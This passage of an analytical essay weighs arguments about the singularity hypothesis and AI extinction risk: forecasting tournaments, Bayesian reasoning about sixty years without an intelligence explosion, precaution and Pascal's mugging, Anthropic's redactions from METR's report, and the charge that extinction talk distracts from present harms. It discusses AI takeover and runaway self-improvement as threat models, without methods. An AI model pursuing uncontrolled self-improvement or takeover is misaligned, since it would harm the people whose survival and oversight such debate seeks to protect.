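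Suppose one person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will replace human researchers by 2035, a 40% chance that an intelligence explosion would follow, and a 25% chance that the explosion would lead to extinction. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of extinction by this route. If recent progress convinces her to raise the first figure to 90%, the result triples to 9%. Someone else may accept the 90% but put each of the other two chances at 5%, which gives about 0.2%. The forecasting record supports the 90%, but it cannot show which of them is right about the other two chances.

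In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so the experts' better record on AI might still be a reason to trust them more about extinction. More answers will be available in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

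### Whether extinction probabilities mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such estimates. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have suggested the Industrial Revolution and animal extinctions as candidates, but neither shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that the count would probably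 imply a very low risk, but only from today's AI.

Another way is to calculate the probability from a tested model. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, even though it has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

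That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to guess high. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

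Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that everyone who takes a position on AI already has a rough probability in mind. Critics who call the risk "negligible" have only expressed theirs in a word that readers will interpret differently. Forecasts of unusual events can also be useful before anyone knows the outcome. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by 2023 at 34%, and they raised it to 70% about two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out. This is a good answer to the claim that unusual events can't be forecast, but wars are far more common than the event in dispute, and forecasters learned the outcome within weeks.

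Hickman argues more convincingly that numbers show where people disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise that estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of coming to believe one in a thousand already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman does not mention the inconsistency, but it supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". Checking for consistency can rule out some sets of beliefs, but it cannot show whether to trust a consistent forecaster who says 10% or a consistent one who says one in a million, which is what governments would need help deciding.

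## How much evidence the claim needs, and whose word counts

People who cannot agree on a probability often argue about who has to prove their case. Critics of the singularity want strong evidence before they take it seriously, while defenders ask why anyone should feel safe without strong evidence that it will not happen.

### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on defenders of the singularity hypothesis. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low *prior probability*, meaning that it is unlikely before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. The singularity hypothesis is extraordinary, he thinks, because it posits such fast and lasting growth. He argues that showing the growth is physically possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, is not enough to make such a claim credible.

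Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how strong the evidence has to be:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so raising it to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. With a prior of 10%, the evidence need only be nine times as likely. Three independent findings, each five times as likely if the claim is true, together multiply the odds by 125. But if three test scores all rose because developers had trained their models on similar problems, they count for little more than one.

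The prior depends on what people compare AI with. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. MIRI compares it with already automated tasks, at which computers soon became far better than humans. Within about a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Chess fits this pattern less well, since programs took about forty years to go from playing complete games to beating the world champion.

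These comparisons bear on different questions. Electricity is a guide to how fast society adopts a technology, and Go is a guide to how good machines become at a task once they can do it. In neither case did the technology take over the research that improves it. Someone who is unsure which comparison to use can average them, weighting each by her confidence in it. Suppose she gives 90% to a comparison that implies a 0.1% chance of an intelligence explosion and 10% to one that implies a 30% chance. Her prior is then about 3%, and nearly all of it comes from the comparison she thinks is probably wrong. A very low prior therefore requires near certainty about which comparison is right.

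Some defenders try to shift the burden of proof to the critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence, and that any system can know only what it learns by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below the human level. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that AI will stay below that level. But not knowing where progress will level off does not show that it will continue far beyond the human level, and AI could also pass that level slowly, without an intelligence explosion.

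The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi sets a stricter standard for the defenders. She calls it baseless to claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a smarter machine. Her argument resembles Popper's about the growth of knowledge. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that by her standard nobody could ever expect an invention before someone knew how to make it. Not knowing how to build something is a reason to be unsure whether or when it will arrive, but it does not make every forecast baseless.

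### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) uses the passage of time as evidence. Good published his argument in 1965, and sixty years later nobody had observed an AI system improving itself in a sustained way. Defenders often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. El Louadi answers that after so long, Bayesian reasoning requires more scepticism.

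He is right that the lack of an explosion counts against the thesis. How much it counts depends on how likely it was that nothing would have happened yet even if the thesis were true. Take the thesis that AI will set off an explosion once it can do AI research by itself, and suppose someone gives it a prior of 10%. She thinks that if it is true, there was still an 80% chance of no explosion so far, because AI would probably not have become able to do the research yet. If the thesis is false, there was certain to be no explosion. Her new probability is

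(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.082

Sixty years without an explosion should therefore lower her probability only from 10% to about 8.2%. This result depends heavily on the 80% figure.

| State of AI so far | Chance of no explosion yet if the thesis is true | New probability of the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere near able to do AI research by itself | 99% | 9.9% |
| Probably not able to | 80% | 8.2% |
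| As likely able as not | 50% | 5.3% |
| Able to for several years | 5% | 0.6% |

If AI had already had the critical ability for years without a singularity, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. The decades in which no machine could write a useful program are hardly evidence against it. El Louadi's argument would be much stronger if machines took over AI research and progress still did not accelerate.

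El Louadi expects defenders to reply that AI has not yet crossed the threshold. He answers that AI's performance has followed smooth curves, with no sudden change, while computing power has grown more than a millionfold. But something that increases smoothly can still cross a threshold. In 1942, physicists in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reactor could not sustain a chain reaction until the 57th layer. Someone who only counted layers would have grown more sceptical with each one, but the physicists measured the neutrons as the pile grew and could predict roughly when the reaction would start. The closest equivalent for AI is to measure how much each improvement in a model speeds up further research.

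El Louadi has better evidence than the sixty years. He reports that in experiments designed to test self-improvement, systems improved slightly for one or two cycles and then stalled. But by his own account, people still set the goals and decided what the systems could change. Many defenders of the singularity argument would therefore have expected these systems to stall too.

New evidence can also outweigh the long wait. Suppose METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is twice as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false. That would raise the thesis's probability from 8.2% to about 15%. Someone who thinks a merely useful tool would have had almost the same effect might consider the finding only 1.2 times as likely if the thesis is true, which would raise the probability to 9.6%.

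### Believing a claim and preparing for it

People can sensibly prepare for something they do not believe will happen. If engineers give a dam a 3% chance of failing this year, people living below it should expect it to hold but still have an evacuation plan. A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. For example, a $1 million precaution that would halve the chance of a $1 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance without it is above 0.2%.

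*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning against an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its main objection is that such dismissals ignore a basic principle of risk management, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. The paper also suggests that people should care about both the short-term and the long-term risks of AI.

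The more a precaution would sacrifice, the more likely a disaster has to be to justify it. Paying outside experts to test new models costs little compared with what is at stake. Halting AI development everywhere would mean giving up far more, including any medicines and other discoveries AI would have produced in the meantime. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance could consistently support the tests and oppose the halt. MIRI's researchers put the chance above 90%, so they can justify drastic measures even if the required probability is high.

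The obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify anything. Howard raised it about infinite losses, but it also applies to very large finite ones. Suppose a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. If you give his story even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, refusing would kill a thousand people on average, so it seems you should pay. If you still refuse, he can name a bigger number. Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of drastic action on AI, named this problem *Pascal's mugging*. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees a similar logic in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good by calculation. If future people matter as much as living ones, a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh all the suffering that AI causes today.

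One answer is that at such tiny probabilities, nobody can tell which action is safer. The stranger might just as well be planning to kill people only if you pay. Likewise, if the only case for halting AI were a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, we could just as easily imagine that the halt prevented an invention humanity needed to survive. The argument for precaution works only if there is evidence that the danger is more likely than such imagined scenarios.

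Most probability estimates in the AI debate are far higher than the stranger's. But if nobody has good grounds for them, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, multiplying them by the world's population does not make them more reliable. Defenders who rely on precaution still need evidence, though less than they would need to show that an intelligence explosion will probably happen.

### Doubting the speed or the direction

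The philosopher Dan Williams accepts part of the critics' case and part of the defenders'. In November 2026, he described a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims: AI will soon improve itself, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. Williams calls himself a responsible sceptic, meaning that he doubts this perspective without denying how quickly AI has improved or assuming that the human mind does something no machine could copy. He doubts it partly because crazy things rarely happen, so he gives it a low prior probability.

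Williams knows of no decisive argument against the singularity perspective. At most, he thinks, the objections show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than believers expect. He concludes that sceptics have to accept that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

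This is a fair description of many objections. Bottlenecks and harder problems would slow AI's progress, but they would not stop it from eventually surpassing people. However, a prediction can be right about the direction and still be of little use. Someone who predicted that the sea would rise ten metres by 2030 would be right that it is rising, but no city should have built walls for ten metres. In the original argument for existential risk, people cannot react in time because AI improves too quickly. Williams's concession therefore supports arguments like Carlsmith's, which do not need an intelligence explosion, more than it supports the original argument.

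### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

AI companies have the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research, and they profit if people believe that it is. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR agreed to let the company redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

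Thirteen days after METR published its report, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which would bring in about $79 billion from the new shares it was selling. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

The timing shows how much money was at stake, but not that Anthropic withheld evidence to help the sale. Investors would probably have welcomed more proof of fast progress, though they might have disliked evidence of danger or obstacles. Outsiders cannot tell what the redacted passages contain. The one known difference between the company's public and private figures does not look like hype. As Brinsa points out, Anthropic told the public in August that its research was not yet going twice as fast, but was less sure of this in private.

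British MPs have tried to see the missing evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

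Byrne has a good point. Fear of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a committee in confidence. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but METR's staff had already read the evidence. Because they had, the public does not depend on Anthropic's word alone. The public still depends on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly mean several things.

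Bayes' theorem can also be used to weigh the word of a witness with something to gain. Suppose a company would announce a breakthrough 90% of the time if it had made one and 60% if it had not. Its announcement multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by only 1.5. Now suppose it would admit to a dangerous fault 20% of the time if there was one and 1% if there was not. The admission multiplies the odds of a fault by 20. People should discount what a company says in its own interest, but not take it as evidence of the opposite.

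It is unclear whether a company gains or loses by warning that its product could kill everyone. Such warnings invite lawsuits and regulation, but O'Sullivan argues that they also justify enormous valuations and make the companies look like the only people who can protect humanity. What a company gives up is better evidence than its warnings of what its leaders believe, though sincere leaders can still be wrong. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a British MP's question refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model, which would presumably reduce its sales. White mentions in a letter that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This is weaker evidence, since the limit would also hold back Anthropic's rivals.

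In September 2026, several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible. He called recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without dealing with the technical obstacles. Some people may use it that way, but Good made the argument decades before commercial chatbots existed, and MIRI makes it to stop AI companies from building superintelligence at all.

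Critics can have motives too. joshdmay suggests in *why smart people make weak arguments* that AI threatens the status and professional identity of intellectuals, who then seize on any argument against it, good or bad. Since both sides may have motives, pointing to them can't show which side is right.

People's interests are a reason to distrust them when we have to take their word for something, but those interests matter much less once others can check the evidence. OpenAI profits from its reputation in mathematics, but when it publishes a proof in Lean, even its critics can run the checker and get the same result. Outsiders can't check the evidence missing from METR's report, so Anthropic's interests matter there.

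### The charge of distraction

Some critics care less about whether the warnings are true than about what they distract people from. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said in 2025 that a few companies were gaining unprecedented power while "public conversation is diverted toward science-fiction scenarios". El Louadi quotes her and agrees. O'Sullivan thinks the public is overlooking people such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm tracks, and moderators who have to look at images of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them out. He complains that governments are meanwhile setting up taskforces for hypothetical future systems.

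Even if warnings about extinction from AI distract people from problems such as poor working conditions, that does not make extinction less likely. News of an approaching asteroid would distract people too. The charge of distraction is about how society divides its attention, and researchers can test it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present problems into separate claims, one of which is that such talk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and alarmed the people who gave the warnings. More investment also need not be a distraction, they add, because some of it could go towards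 solving present problems.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

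The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

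The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people forget about present harms, but they do not show what years of such coverage might do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open the effect on institutions, including what those institutions fund and regulate. A parliament has limited time, so work on one danger can displace work on another even if people worry about both. To test this part of the charge, researchers could compare how much time and money legislatures and funders devoted to present harms before and after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023. They could also check whether those that took up extinction most eagerly cut back the most on everything else.
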